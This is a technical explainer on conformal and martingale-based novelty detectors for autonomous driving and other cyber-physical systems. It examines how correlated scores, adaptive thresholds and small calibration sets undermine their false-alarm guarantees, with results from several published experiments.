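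The player must also base each bet only on past p-values. Someone who could see the scores might notice that the early ones were unusually low, expect small p-values to follow, and bet accordingly, which would make the game unfair. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that a martingale with respect to the complete data must stay constant on exchangeable sequences, so it could never provide any evidence.

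Novel inputs also join a growing calibration set, which makes later novelty look more ordinary. Growing the set removes only the dependence that comes from sharing a calibration set, so the theorem doesn't apply if the inputs themselves are correlated.

### An experiment that changes only label reuse

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how correlated scores affect a martingale alarm. The monitor is applied to forecasting models. At every time step, a model predicts the next 96 values of a series, such as hourly electricity use. The label is the 96 true values. Once they are known, the monitor adds up the squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. A high score means an unusually bad forecast, so the score serves as a nonconformity score. Because a new forecast starts at every step, consecutive labels share 95 of their 96 values.

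To isolate the effect of this overlap, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changes, including the properties of the noise. They gave the scorer the true mean and variance. One version drew new noise for each label, while the other used overlapping slices of a single noise series as the labels. Individual scores had the same distribution in both versions, and all other settings were the same.

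They ran each version 60 times for 20,000 steps. Each run used a growing calibration set, an average of 19 power martingales with κ from 0.05 to 0.95, and an alarm threshold of 20. If the scores were exchangeable, Ville's inequality would allow on average at most 3 false alarms in 60 runs. They also repeated the comparison with an adapter, a filter that learns to correct the forecasts as labels arrive. The ranges in the table come from three repetitions with different random tie-breaking.

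| Runs that crossed the threshold | Fresh noise | Overlapping labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer knows the true values | 2 or 3 of 60 | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Adapter learns from the labels | 1 or 2 of 60 | 54 or 55 of 60 |

The columns differ only in whether labels are reused, so the reuse must cause the extra false alarms. Han and colleagues also prove that the overlapping scores aren't exchangeable. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair of scores would have the same correlation. Here, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, so neighbours are almost identical, while scores 96 or more steps apart are independent.

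Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. When the scorer knows the true values, the remaining scores are independent, and Han and colleagues prove that Ville's inequality applies again. In the simulation, 0.9% of the spaced sequences crossed the threshold. Each had only 208 or 209 scores, but that doesn't by itself explain the low rate, because 73.5% of blocks with the same number of consecutive scores crossed. Spacing worked about as well with the learning adapter, though no theorem covers that case, because each score depends on earlier labels through what the adapter has learned.

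The contrast persisted with forecasts of 24 and 192 steps, with heavy-tailed noise, and with noise correlated from step to step. Spacing stopped working when the noise level rose and fell in a cycle of 5,000 steps and the scorer assumed a constant level. In that case, between 37% and 40% of the spaced sequences crossed, with or without overlapping labels. Scores 96 steps apart come from nearly the same phase of the cycle, much as images 29 seconds apart come from the same sunny drive.

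Another simulation by Han and colleagues shows that exchangeable data aren't enough if the score changes during operation. The adapter was still learning the noise variance, and as its estimate settled, the average score climbed from 90 to 96. New scores therefore tended to outrank old ones, and the p-values were too small. The deployment version of the monitor, which calibrates on the latest 250 scores and resets its capital after each alarm, raised false alarms in all 60 runs, even on shuffled data. Starting the variance estimate at its true value reduced this to 2 runs in 60.

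### The same monitor on real data

Han and colleagues then replayed scores saved from five public data sets: two of transformer temperatures, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. They combined three forecasting models, three random seeds, two schedules for revealing the labels and two versions of the adapter, which gave 180 runs. The martingale with the growing calibration set crossed 20 in all 180. If the scores were exchangeable, at most 9 runs would cross on average, by Ville's inequality.

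A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. All 90 runs in which the adapter learned all its noise settings crossed a threshold of one million, and 80 of them crossed 100 million.

The result shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for these scores, but not why. Nobody had tampered with the recordings, but the weather or traffic may have changed during recording, in which case some of the alarms weren't strictly false. The 180 runs also come from only five recordings, so they are far from 180 independent trials.

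Spacing the saved scores 96 steps apart greatly reduced alarms here too. With the same adapter version, the martingale crossed its threshold on 63% or 67% of consecutive blocks, depending on the label schedule, compared with 3% or 4% of spaced sequences. The drop is consistent with label overlap causing alarms, but spacing also weakens every other kind of short-range dependence. Han and colleagues therefore tested scores without the overlap. When they scored just one of the 96 forecast values at a time, so that no two scores shared a true value, the martingale still crossed in 21 to 90 of 90 runs, depending on how far ahead the value lay. It also crossed in all 45 runs on the errors of the original forecasting models with no adapter. The forecast errors were evidently already dependent, and the overlap amplified that dependence.

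The order of the forecast errors clearly mattered. When Han and colleagues shuffled the errors across each whole recording and reran the adapter, the number of runs with a crossing fell from all 45 to 5 or 8. That is still more than the 2.25 that Ville's inequality would allow, perhaps because the adapter keeps learning from the shuffled errors.

Spacing out the scores helped less in live use. When the deployment version of the monitor received only every 96th score, it raised an alarm in 11 of 45 runs instead of all 45. But the alarm rate per score it received fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 per thousand, so most of the improvement came from checking 96 times less often.

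A low number of false alarms can also be misleading. A single power martingale with κ = 0.1 crossed the alarm threshold in 5 of 90 runs, close to the 4.5 that the bound allows. But it loses capital on every p-value above 0.077. Late in each run, its capital was so close to zero that it could not plausibly have recovered within 960 steps, however strange the data became.

### Why a single threshold suffers less

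The overlapping labels in the simulation would hardly affect a detector that judges one score at a time. The switch-coefficient bound for fixed thresholds implies that calibrating on 20,000 such scores raises the average false-alarm probability by at most half a percentage point. The false alarms would come in clusters, but clustering doesn't change their average rate.

A pooled alarm is very sensitive to clusters of similar scores. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the martingale's capital by 2.5. If the next nine scores are near copies of the first, the capital grows by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The capital grows as if the scores were independent, in which case ten p-values that small in a row would have a probability of about one in 100 trillion, but for near copies the probability is close to 4%.

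In the simulation, the sum of a long series of overlapping scores has about 96 times the variance it would have if the scores were independent. A stretch of 96 scores therefore carries about as much evidence as one independent score, but the martingale multiplies in 96 factors. A run of 20,000 steps contains about 208 separate stretches, so a few will be high by chance. Bets with κ near 1 lose very little between the high stretches, so they still have most of their capital when one arrives. A single bet with κ = 0.9 crossed the alarm threshold in all 90 saved real-data runs, compared with 43 for κ = 0.5.

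The correlation from a shared calibration set is far weaker, but it does not decay over time. Overlapping labels inflate the variance by a factor that levels off at 96, whereas the shared calibration set inflates it by 1 + γ, which keeps growing for as long as the detector pools. A correlation of 0.05% between p-values does not change the average rate of single alarms, but it is enough to quadruple the error rate of a Fisher test that pools for five minutes.

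A designer can still pool correlated scores by calibrating the pooled quantity itself, instead of relying on the chi-square distribution or Ville's inequality. As with single alarms, the calibration uses one score per drive, here the highest value the martingale reaches. With scores as correlated as those of Han and colleagues, the resulting threshold would probably be far above 20.

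## Thresholds that adjust during operation: what they guarantee and what they miss

A fixed threshold goes out of date when normal conditions drift. At the water-treatment plant, false alarms became about ten times as common within two years. Correlation in the data has a similar effect, because the calibration data may cover only a small part of the conditions in which the detector will operate. An adaptive threshold responds to both problems by changing after every input, depending on whether that input raised an alarm.

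Let α be the target alarm rate, and let η, the gain, be a small positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. After each input,

new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α),

where e is 1 if the input raised an alarm and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet input lowers it by 0.005. Nine quiet inputs cancel one alarm, so the threshold holds steady on average when one input in ten raises an alarm.

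### The long-run alarm rate

Adding up the updates over T inputs gives

final threshold − initial threshold = η × (number of alarms − αT),

and dividing by ηT gives

alarm rate − α = (final threshold − initial threshold)/(ηT).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided the threshold stays within a fixed range, which it does if the scores do. A threshold above the highest possible score produces no alarms, so it falls, and one below the lowest possible score produces an alarm every time, so it rises. If scores lie between 0 and 10 and η is 0.05, the threshold can never be more than 10.05 from its starting value. The alarm rate over an hour at 20 images per second is therefore within 0.3 percentage points of the target.

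This derivation doesn't use probability, so it doesn't require exchangeability. It holds for correlated scores and even for scores chosen by an adversary.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for prediction intervals. This version adjusts the significance level instead of the threshold, which also works for unbounded scores because in a detector a level below 0 would mean no alarms and a level above 1 would mean constant alarms. With the paper's step size of 0.005 and a target error rate of 10%, the error rate over T steps is within 181/T of the target, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. Intervals with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility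 of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage.

### What the bound counts

A forecaster aims only to limit how often the interval misses the true value, and a threshold that adjusts during operation guarantees this. In a novelty detector, the same guarantee limits the total frequency of alarms, correct or false, but does not bound the probability of a false alarm on a normal input.

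Suppose half the images are grey frames from a failing camera, and they score lower than any normal image of a road. With α = 0.1, the threshold settles where the overall alarm rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but the false-alarm rate on normal images is 20% and the detector misses every grey frame.

The bound also limits how far the alarm rate can fall below its target. During an hour of entirely normal driving, the threshold keeps falling until about 10% of the images score above it, even if the scores barely vary.

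Gibbs and Candès note that their long-run result does not bound the error probability at a single time step. They separately prove that this probability is close to the target on average if conditions change slowly and the changes follow a Markov chain that has already settled into its long-run behaviour.

### How many alarms a fault adds

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, uses the same sum to calculate how many extra alarms a fault causes. The analysis assumes that a fault adds to the score and that the remaining noise is drawn independently from one distribution that can produce any value.

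A fault that raises all later scores by δ adds about δ/η alarms in total, however long it lasts. With η = 0.05 and δ = 2, that is about 40 alarms.

This follows from comparing two copies of the detector that receive the same noise, one with the fault and one without. Relative to its scores, the faulty copy's threshold starts 2 units too low. Whenever a noise value falls in this gap, only the faulty copy raises an alarm. Its threshold rises by 0.045 while the other falls by 0.005, so the gap shrinks by 0.05. On all other inputs the two thresholds move together. Closing the gap therefore takes 40 extra alarms, and afterwards both copies raise alarms on the same inputs. If δ is not a multiple of η, a gap smaller than η remains, and the number of extra alarms stays within one of δ/η.

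At 20 images per second, if the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, about 30 of the 40 extra alarms come in the first five seconds. An operator who ignores that burst will not get another. If the fault later disappears, the threshold is 2 units too high and needs at least 400 images, or 20 seconds, to come down. During that time, the detector is less sensitive to any other fault.

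A gradual fault is harder to notice. If it raises the score by c per input, the threshold has to rise by c per input on average to keep up. The average rise is η × (alarm rate − α), so

alarm rate = α + c/η.

With η = 0.05 and c = 0.0005, the alarm rate is 11% instead of 10%. After an hour at 20 images per second, the score has risen by 36 standard deviations and the alarm rate is still 11%. The formula holds for c below η(1 − α), here 0.045, which is the most the threshold can rise in one step. If a fault raises the score faster than that, the alarm rate goes to 100%.

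Atarmla checked these formulas in simulations with α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and bell-curve noise.

| Fault | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 20 extra alarms | 20 in each of 50 runs |
| Step of 3 | 60 extra alarms | 60 in each of 50 runs |
| Step of 0.53 | 10.6 extra alarms | 10 to 11, average 10.5 |
| Ramp of 0.001 per input | 12% alarm rate | 12.00% |
| Ramp of 0.008 per input | 26% alarm rate | 26.00% |
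| Ramp of 0.05 per input | 100% alarm rate | 100% |

The simulations apply the update rule to noise that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how a detector behaves on real sensor data. When scores are correlated, the number of extra alarms still equals the extra rise in the threshold divided by η. Independence matters, however, for showing that the threshold catches up with the fault and how soon it does.

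Statistical tests can still detect a small rise in the alarm rate. If alarms were independent, the rate over 800 inputs would have a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points. The actual figure is 0.40, because each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely. Atarmla ran two detectors that monitored this rate, one calibrated to each figure. Neither flagged fault-free data. When a drift added 1.6 points to the alarm rate, the detector calibrated to 0.40 detected it in all 40 runs, and the other in 12%.

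An even simpler remedy is to cap the threshold, since it rises along with the fault. Both remedies work if the scores don't drift in normal operation, but designers usually adapt the threshold because the scores do drift.

### Faults that look like tolerated drift

Suppose normal changes in daylight can raise or lower the score by up to 1 unit an hour, and the designer requires a false-alarm probability of at most α under every such drift. A fault then starts to raise the score by 2 units an hour while the changing light lowers it by 1. The score rises by 1 unit an hour, as it could from daylight alone. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the requirement also limits the probability of an alarm during the fault to α.

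Atarmla states this as a general theorem. If a fault equals the difference between two tolerated drifts, there is a tolerated drift under which any detector that meets the requirement catches the fault with probability at most α. This holds however the detector works and however long it runs. The proof assumes only that drift and fault add to the score and leave the noise unchanged. If the tolerated drifts are all those with speed up to v, their differences are exactly the drifts with speed up to 2v, so the fault's final size is irrelevant.

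The paper's claim that all these faults are invisible to any detector is too strong for the faster ones. A fault slower than v is undetectable even when nothing else changes, because it looks like a tolerated drift. A fault between v and 2v is hidden only if a normal drift happens to offset part of it. Atarmla acknowledges that the theorem describes the worst case and that detection may be possible on average. A second sensor that responds to the fault but not to daylight would help, because the two situations would no longer produce the same data.

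Faults just outside this class are still hard to detect. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Atarmla bounds the detection probability by α plus a total variation distance. This term depends on the Euclidean distance, taken over all inputs, between the combined path of drift and fault and the nearest tolerated drift. If that Euclidean distance is σ, the detection probability is at most α + 0.38.

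The theorem applies to both fixed and adaptive detectors. With an adaptive threshold, though, the gain η can determine which drifts count as tolerated. At η = 0.05, any drift of up to 0.0005 per input keeps the long-run alarm rate within one percentage point of the target. An operator who treats every such drift as normal has accepted a limit set by the gain, without asking whether daylight or wear could cause the drift. Reducing η to 0.005 makes a drift of 0.0005 per input add ten points to the alarm rate instead of one. But a harmless jump of 2 units, perhaps on entering a tunnel, then causes 400 extra alarms instead of 40.

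Atarmla cites Hong's (2026) experiments in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* as an example of this kind of failure. Hong added gradual drift to the observations of four simulated robots and found a sharp boundary in drift speed, below which detectors almost never raised an alarm. Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector reacted. At one drift speed, it fell after 25 steps on average, with no alarms.

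These results only weakly support the formulas, because the thresholds of Hong's detectors did not adapt. The detectors compared prediction errors with a fixed baseline from the first 300 steps of each run. They probably missed slow drift because it stayed small compared with the noise during the remaining 700 steps. In Hopper, the drift was so fast that the robot fell before the detectors could gather enough evidence.

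### Weighted calibration on drifting signals

Adaptation can still improve a detector in practice. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use forecasting networks that have already learned from large collections of time series and need no further training. The nonconformity score is the forecast error. Each past score has a weight between 0 and 1, and the p-value is

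(1 + total weight of past scores at least as high)/(1 + total weight of all past scores).

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The method regularly adjusts the weights to make recent p-values as close to uniform as possible, which favours past errors that resemble current ones. It calculates a p-value for each forecast from 1 to 15 steps ahead and takes the median.

As in the earlier bound for non-exchangeable data, the false-alarm probability can exceed ε by up to an average of total variation distances. The average is now weighted, so giving less weight to outdated scores can reduce the excess. However, the distances are unknown in practice, and the underlying theorem assumes fixed weights, whereas this method learns them from the scores.

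Martinez Gil and colleagues compared the method with fixed conformal calibration on seven collections of real signals. With the forecasting model Chronos, the average false-alarm rate was 7.7%, against 11.1% for fixed calibration. The gap between the false-alarm rate and the chosen p-value threshold averaged 2.5 percentage points, against 3.8. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises detection over all thresholds, was 0.355 against 0.310, so detection didn't suffer. The results are encouraging but varied widely between collections. Each method's threshold was also chosen afterwards, using the anomaly labels, to give its best detection score, so the false-alarm rates don't compare the two methods at the same ε.

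The method can also adapt to a fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that it detects the start of an anomalous stretch and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which they count as an advantage because it reduces alarms. That suits an operator who acts on the first alarm, but a slow fault may never cause one. Their synthetic tests can't detect this problem because the tests treat all drift as normal and measure how well the p-values follow the drifting signal.

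### Predicting collisions and checking the outcome

A threshold that adapts using only its own alarms can control only how often they occur. If the system later receives data on what happened, it can control a more useful measure of error.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict collisions instead of detecting novelty. They point out that novel inputs are often harmless. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, many changes to gravity and the pole made the motion very unusual, but the controller still kept the pole upright.

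Their monitor predicts a car's path over the next five time steps, finds the car's smallest distance from any obstacle, and subtracts a required safety distance to get the predicted clearance. It raises an alarm if this clearance is smaller than a margin. Five steps later, the true clearance is known, and the monitor checks whether the prediction overestimated it by more than the margin. The adaptive rule uses this error, instead of the alarm, to adjust the margin.

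The same sum now shows that the margin is too small in about 10% of predictions over the long run, under any change in conditions. The number of alarms can rise when driving becomes more dangerous. The 10% result requires the outcomes to become known, and Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and all obstacles.

The tests used two simulated cars. One was a small F1Tenth race car in a hallway 1.5 metres wide, with some of its laser distance readings removed or made noisy. The other drove on a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, after training with only one. The table shows the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of alarms that were correct. The last column gives the results when the monitor also retrained its path predictor on cases with large errors.

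| Condition | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sensor readings missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Strong sensor noise | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With up to five other vehicles, the fixed margin was large enough for only 64% of predictions instead of the intended 90%. Adapting the margin raised the share of violations predicted from 90% to 97%, but also caused more false alarms.

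The results with missing sensor readings show the limits of controlling an average. The fixed margin was already large enough for 88% of predictions, so the adaptive rule had little to correct, yet the fixed and adaptive versions both failed to predict 44% of the violations. The path predictor was worst at corners, so its errors were probably concentrated where collisions were likely. Only retraining fixed this, and it requires data from the new condition.

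### Using expert labels to limit misses

Labels that identify novel inputs make it possible to guarantee a limit on the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), an expert checks every input that raises an alarm and a random 20% of those that don't. Each missed novelty (a "false positive" in the paper's terms) found in the random sample counts as five, which gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate. The detector then uses whichever threshold raises the fewest alarms while keeping an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at or below 5%. This method doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, which depends on how well the score separates normal from novel inputs.

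At first there are too few labels, so every input raises an alarm and goes to the expert. In simulations, this phase lasted 1,770 inputs when 20% of inputs were novel and 14,167 when 2.5% were. In both cases, about 354 of those inputs were novel. An expert might be able to label every medical scan, but not 20 camera images a second.

The guarantee assumes independent inputs and novelty that always comes from the same distribution. When Vishwakarma and colleagues changed the type of novelty partway through a test, the miss rate rose above 5% until enough new labels had arrived. Their experiments also used a narrower confidence limit than the proven one, with constants tuned by simulation.

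*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labels to retrain the score. When the novelty did not change, the miss rate stayed below 5% and false alarms became much rarer than with a fixed score. However, the proof covers a more cautious version of the method than the one tested. When the novelty changed from photographs of places to photographs of objects and animals, the miss rate at first rose further above 5% than with a fixed score, because retraining had fitted the score to the old novelty.

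## Driving experiments with inductive conformal detectors

In most driving experiments with conformal detectors, an algorithm combines many p-values, computed from one fixed calibration set, into a single alarm. The ICAD bound doesn't cover that alarm, so researchers have to measure its error rate by counting false alarms.

Cai and Koutsoukos published the first of these studies in 2020, using the simulated braking system. They repeated it in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022), with more tests and a different account of the theory.

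### Two scores for camera images

The first score is the squared reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes instead of a single code. The detector draws N codes from this distribution and scores the reconstruction from each, so one camera image gives N scores and N p-values.

The other score comes from a deep SVDD (support vector data description) network, which is trained to map all training images close to one fixed point, the centre of a hypersphere. The score is the squared distance between an image's output and that centre, on the assumption that unfamiliar images are mapped further away. A network that mapped every image to the centre would fit the training data perfectly and detect nothing, so the designers leave out the components that would make this solution easy to reach.

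Both networks were trained on the same 8,160 images as the distance estimator. The 2,040 calibration images came from simulations with the same random settings. A simulated stop lasts about 140 images, so 2,040 images would fill only about 15 complete stops. In the 2022 version, Cai and Koutsoukos recommend shuffling the images before dividing them between training and calibration, because neighbouring images are correlated. But shuffling doesn't change the order of the images in a new drive, and it puts near copies of calibration images into the training set.

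A nearest-neighbour score took about two seconds per image, while SVDD took about two milliseconds. The autoencoder with N = 20 took about 75 milliseconds in the 2020 tests. The braking system receives an image every 50 milliseconds, so this version could not have kept up.

### How the p-values become an alarm

For the autoencoder, the alarm works as follows.

1. Compute N p-values for the current image, one per reconstruction.
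2. Combine them into a simple mixture martingale, M.
3. Add ln M − δ to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds τ.

One of the tested settings was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If all ten p-values take their smallest possible value, 1/2,041, then ln M is about 44 and the sum rises by about 38. The alarm therefore needs at least five such images in a row, or a quarter of a second. (This uses the "plus one" formula. A p-value of zero would make M infinite.)

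SVDD gives only one score per image, so its detector computes M from the latest N images and raises an alarm when ln M exceeds τ.

The designer chooses N, δ and τ, and none of them is a false-alarm probability. The significance level ε plays no part in the decision. Cai and Koutsoukos found δ and τ with what they call a simple search, aiming for an average detection delay below 25 images. In the 2022 version they also aimed for very few false alarms, and they note that examples of novel data can help with tuning. A table in *CODiT* nevertheless lists the autoencoder detector as having a false-alarm guarantee.

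### Several p-values from one image

A theoretical bound for the autoencoder alarm would need the N p-values to be independent. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos argued that they were, because the detector draws the N codes independently from the same distribution. But that distribution depends on the image, so if the autoencoder reconstructs something in the image badly, drawing more codes mostly repeats the same evidence. In one normal drive, it reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed the sign.

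If the ten reconstructions of each image are so similar that all ten p-values are equal, M exceeds 20 whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.113, which happens for 11% of normal images. With independent p-values, Ville's inequality would limit this to 5%. The relative discrepancy grows with the threshold. M exceeds one million whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.02, so 2% of normal images would pass a threshold that at most one in a million should pass.

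Cai and Koutsoukos withdrew the claim in 2022, writing that the N p-values "are not independent and uniformly distributed" because the reconstructions come from a distribution that depends on the input rather than the one that produced the calibration data. They keep the martingale as a heuristic that grows when many p-values are small.

They were more cautious about SVDD from the start, warning in 2020 that successive images are correlated, so a martingale over the whole drive "will increase continuously even for in-distribution examples". Limiting the martingale to the last N images stops this growth but does not make those images independent. In the 2022 version they choose N by measuring the average autocorrelation of the scores, which falls below 0.1 once the time scale exceeds nine images. This does little to justify the choice, because a longer window still contains the same strongly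 correlated neighbours.

The published results contain a sign of this correlation. With N = 20 and τ = 16, the SVDD detector raised one false alarm in 108 normal drives. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the chance of M exceeding e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) in any given window would be at most 1 in 8.9 million. The 108 drives contain about 15,000 windows, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be below 0.2%. Correlated images are the most likely explanation, although a single p-value of zero would also have been enough to trigger the alarm.

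### Two hundred simulated stops

In the main test, each simulated drive began with a rain setting between 0 and 10. After 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the setting began to increase by 0.1 to 0.5 per image. It stayed at or below 20 in 108 drives and exceeded it in the other 92. The table gives the range of results over six settings of each detector in the 2020 study.

| | False alarms in 108 normal drives | Misses in 92 heavy-rain drives | Average delay |
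|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.6 to 19.8 images |
| SVDD | 0 to 2 | 0 | 12.0 to 20.9 images |

These results are good, but they come from a limited number of drives. When no false alarms were observed, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% of normal drives, at 95% confidence. When no misses were observed, the corresponding limit is 3.2% of heavy-rain drives. For a setting with two false alarms, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 5.7%. The 108 normal drives also total only about 13 minutes of simulated driving. If the detector ran continuously under the same conditions, zero false alarms in 13 minutes would be compatible with as many as 14 an hour.

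Even these limits assume that the settings were fixed before the test. Neither version of the study describes using separate drives to choose the thresholds, so the 200 test drives probably served that purpose too. If so, the true error rates are likely to be somewhat higher than the measured ones. When Cai and Koutsoukos later tuned the detectors to give zero false alarms, the detectors missed between zero and two of the 92 heavy-rain drives, depending on the settings.

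The running sum contributed a lot to the autoencoder's performance. Cai and Koutsoukos report that the martingale's distributions for normal and novel images overlapped by about 32%, and conclude that using the martingale directly would cause many false alarms. The running sum therefore made the alarm usable, but the conformal theory doesn't cover that step.

During a delay of 19 images the rain would rise by another 2 to 10 points. The distance estimates were still accurate just above a setting of 20, so a late alarm could still have come in time. But each simulation stopped at the first alarm, so the experiment can't show whether a fallback controller would have prevented the collision.

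The 2022 version moves towards detecting estimation errors by using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences the distance estimate. Weighting the reconstruction error by this influence makes the detector less sensitive to details that don't affect the distance estimate. With the same thresholds, the weighting delayed the autoencoder's alarm by about four images on average. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the later alarm more consistent with the growth of the estimation error.

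They also tested attacks in which black lines painted on the road mislead a self-driving network at a corner. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked drives, including the 36 in which the car did not crash. They don't report how many false alarms it raised on unpainted corners, and a detector that always raised an alarm would also have caught all 105 attacks.

### A score for the order of images

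A frozen camera keeps sending the same image, which may look normal. A detector that scores images one at a time cannot detect the freeze, and *CODiT* reports that the autoencoder detector performed poorly on simulated frozen cameras. A skidding car poses a similar problem, because the skid is visible only in how the view changes.

CODiT therefore scores windows of 16 consecutive images. It applies a random transformation to the window, chosen from five:

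- playing it at double speed
- shuffling the images
- reversing their order
- reversing only the second half
- leaving the window unchanged.

A network trained on normal driving then predicts which transformation was applied. The nonconformity score is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The network is meant to learn how normal scenes move, so its predictions should be less accurate when the movement or the images are unfamiliar.

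The detector repeats this 20 times per window and combines the 20 p-values with Fisher's method. It raises an alarm if the combined p-value is below ε.

The weather tests used 20 training drives and 13 calibration drives. CODiT calibrates on one randomly chosen window per drive, so each calibration set had only 13 windows. No single p-value could be lower than 1/14, or about 0.071, so an alarm based on one p-value would never sound at ε = 0.05.

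Pooling the p-values with Fisher's method appears to remove this limit, but the result is valid only if the p-values are independent. If all 20 equal 1/14, the combined p-value is about 0.00000008, which would be remarkably strong evidence from a comparison with 13 drives.

### Why repeated transformations are not independent tests

*CODiT* states in its proof that the p-values are independent because the detector chooses the transformations independently and draws a new set of calibration windows for each one. But all 20 scores come from the same test window, and the calibration sets are all drawn from the same 13 drives.

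When a car waits at a red light with nothing moving in view, the images are almost identical, so reversing or shuffling them changes almost nothing. The network can do no better than give each of the five transformations a probability of 1/5, which produces a score of ln 5, about 1.6, every time. If that is higher than the usual score for a moving scene, all 20 p-values will be low even though nothing is wrong. For the same reason, this score can't easily distinguish a stationary scene from a frozen camera.

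In the extreme case where all 20 p-values are equal, Fisher's method raises an alarm at ε = 0.05 whenever the shared value is 3/14 or less. A normal window then causes a false alarm with probability 3/14, or 21%.

Real windows will fall somewhere between this case and independence. On a data set of skidding cars, with 14 calibration windows, the measured false-alarm rate was below ε at every level from 0.05 to 0.50. This is evidence against the extreme case, but the small calibration set also helped keep the rate low. With so few windows, even independent p-values have an average −ln p of 0.85 instead of 1, which makes Fisher's method conservative. Dependence between the p-values may have offset part of that margin. The experiment also pooled only five p-values per test window, whereas the weather tests pooled 20.

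The paper's main false-alarm experiment dropped the rule of one window per drive. It used all the overlapping windows from 34 calibration drives, about 862, and tested on 14 other drives. Over five random splits, the average false-alarm rate was close to ε. This result is useful, but the theorem doesn't cover the procedure used. A second experiment, on simulated driving, used about 2,800 overlapping windows from 27 drives and also gave rates close to ε. Neither experiment tested an ε below 0.05, and 0.05 is far too high for a detector that checks 20 windows a second.

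*CODiT* also acknowledges that its theorem covers only one window, because the detector uses the same calibration sets for every window in a sequence.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), the journal version, extends the method to whole drives of any length. It computes a combined p-value for each sliding window and then merges these values, for example by taking their harmonic mean or applying a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate among the windows. The Bonferroni correction allows any dependence between windows if each window's p-value is valid. But each p-value still comes from applying Fisher's method to repeated tests of one window, so the original independence problem remains.

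### Missed fog

The weather tests in *CODiT* also show how much the choice of score matters. They include the autoencoder detector and two others. One, by Ramakrishna and colleagues, also uses conformal p-values but scores the compressed code instead of the reconstruction. The other, by Feng and colleagues, uses optical flow, the apparent motion between images. The table shows the percentage of novel windows each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

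| Condition | Autoencoder | Compressed code | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.3% | 2.75% | 28% | 98.05% |
| Snow | 0% | 99.7% | 78% | 86% |
| Night | 1.8% | 72% | 0.4% | 95% |

The original table is easy to misread because it calls normal windows "positive" and novel ones "negative". Its "true negative rate at 90% true positive rate" is the share of novel windows flagged when the detector accepts 90% of normal ones. (The accompanying text gives 95%, which would make the false-alarm rate 5%.)

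The autoencoder did worse than chance on fog, since flagging windows at random would have caught 10% of it. Fog and darkness remove detail, and a smoother image is probably easier to reconstruct, so it would score lower than a clear one. The compressed-code detector caught nearly all the snow and almost none of the fog.

These percentages compare the scores at a fixed false-alarm rate and do not test the theorem. They come from overlapping windows in only 27 drives, so the second decimal place in 98.05% means very little.

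### A detector that allows for dependence

Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, address the dependence between images directly. Their detector stores a small set of typical training images, 141 in the braking experiment, and scores a new image by its distance from the most similar one. They replace Fisher's method with the harmonic mean of the p-values in a short window,

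n/(1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ),

and raise an alarm when it falls below a critical value ξ, slightly smaller than ε.

If all the p-values are equal, their harmonic mean is that same value, so a normal window raises an alarm with probability ξ and perfect correlation does not raise the false-alarm rate. Some other kinds of dependence do raise it. Suppose two p-values add up to 2ξ whenever either is below 2ξ. In those cases their harmonic mean is at most ξ, so the false-alarm rate is 2ξ. Neighbouring images tend to have similar p-values, so this example is not a serious worry for video.

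Yang and colleagues repeated the heavy-rain test with 26 normal drives and 74 novel ones, using windows of six images and ε = 0.01.

| Detector | False alarms in 26 normal drives | Misses in 74 heavy-rain drives |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images, harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 2 | 0 |
| A compressed-code detector | 0 | 74 |

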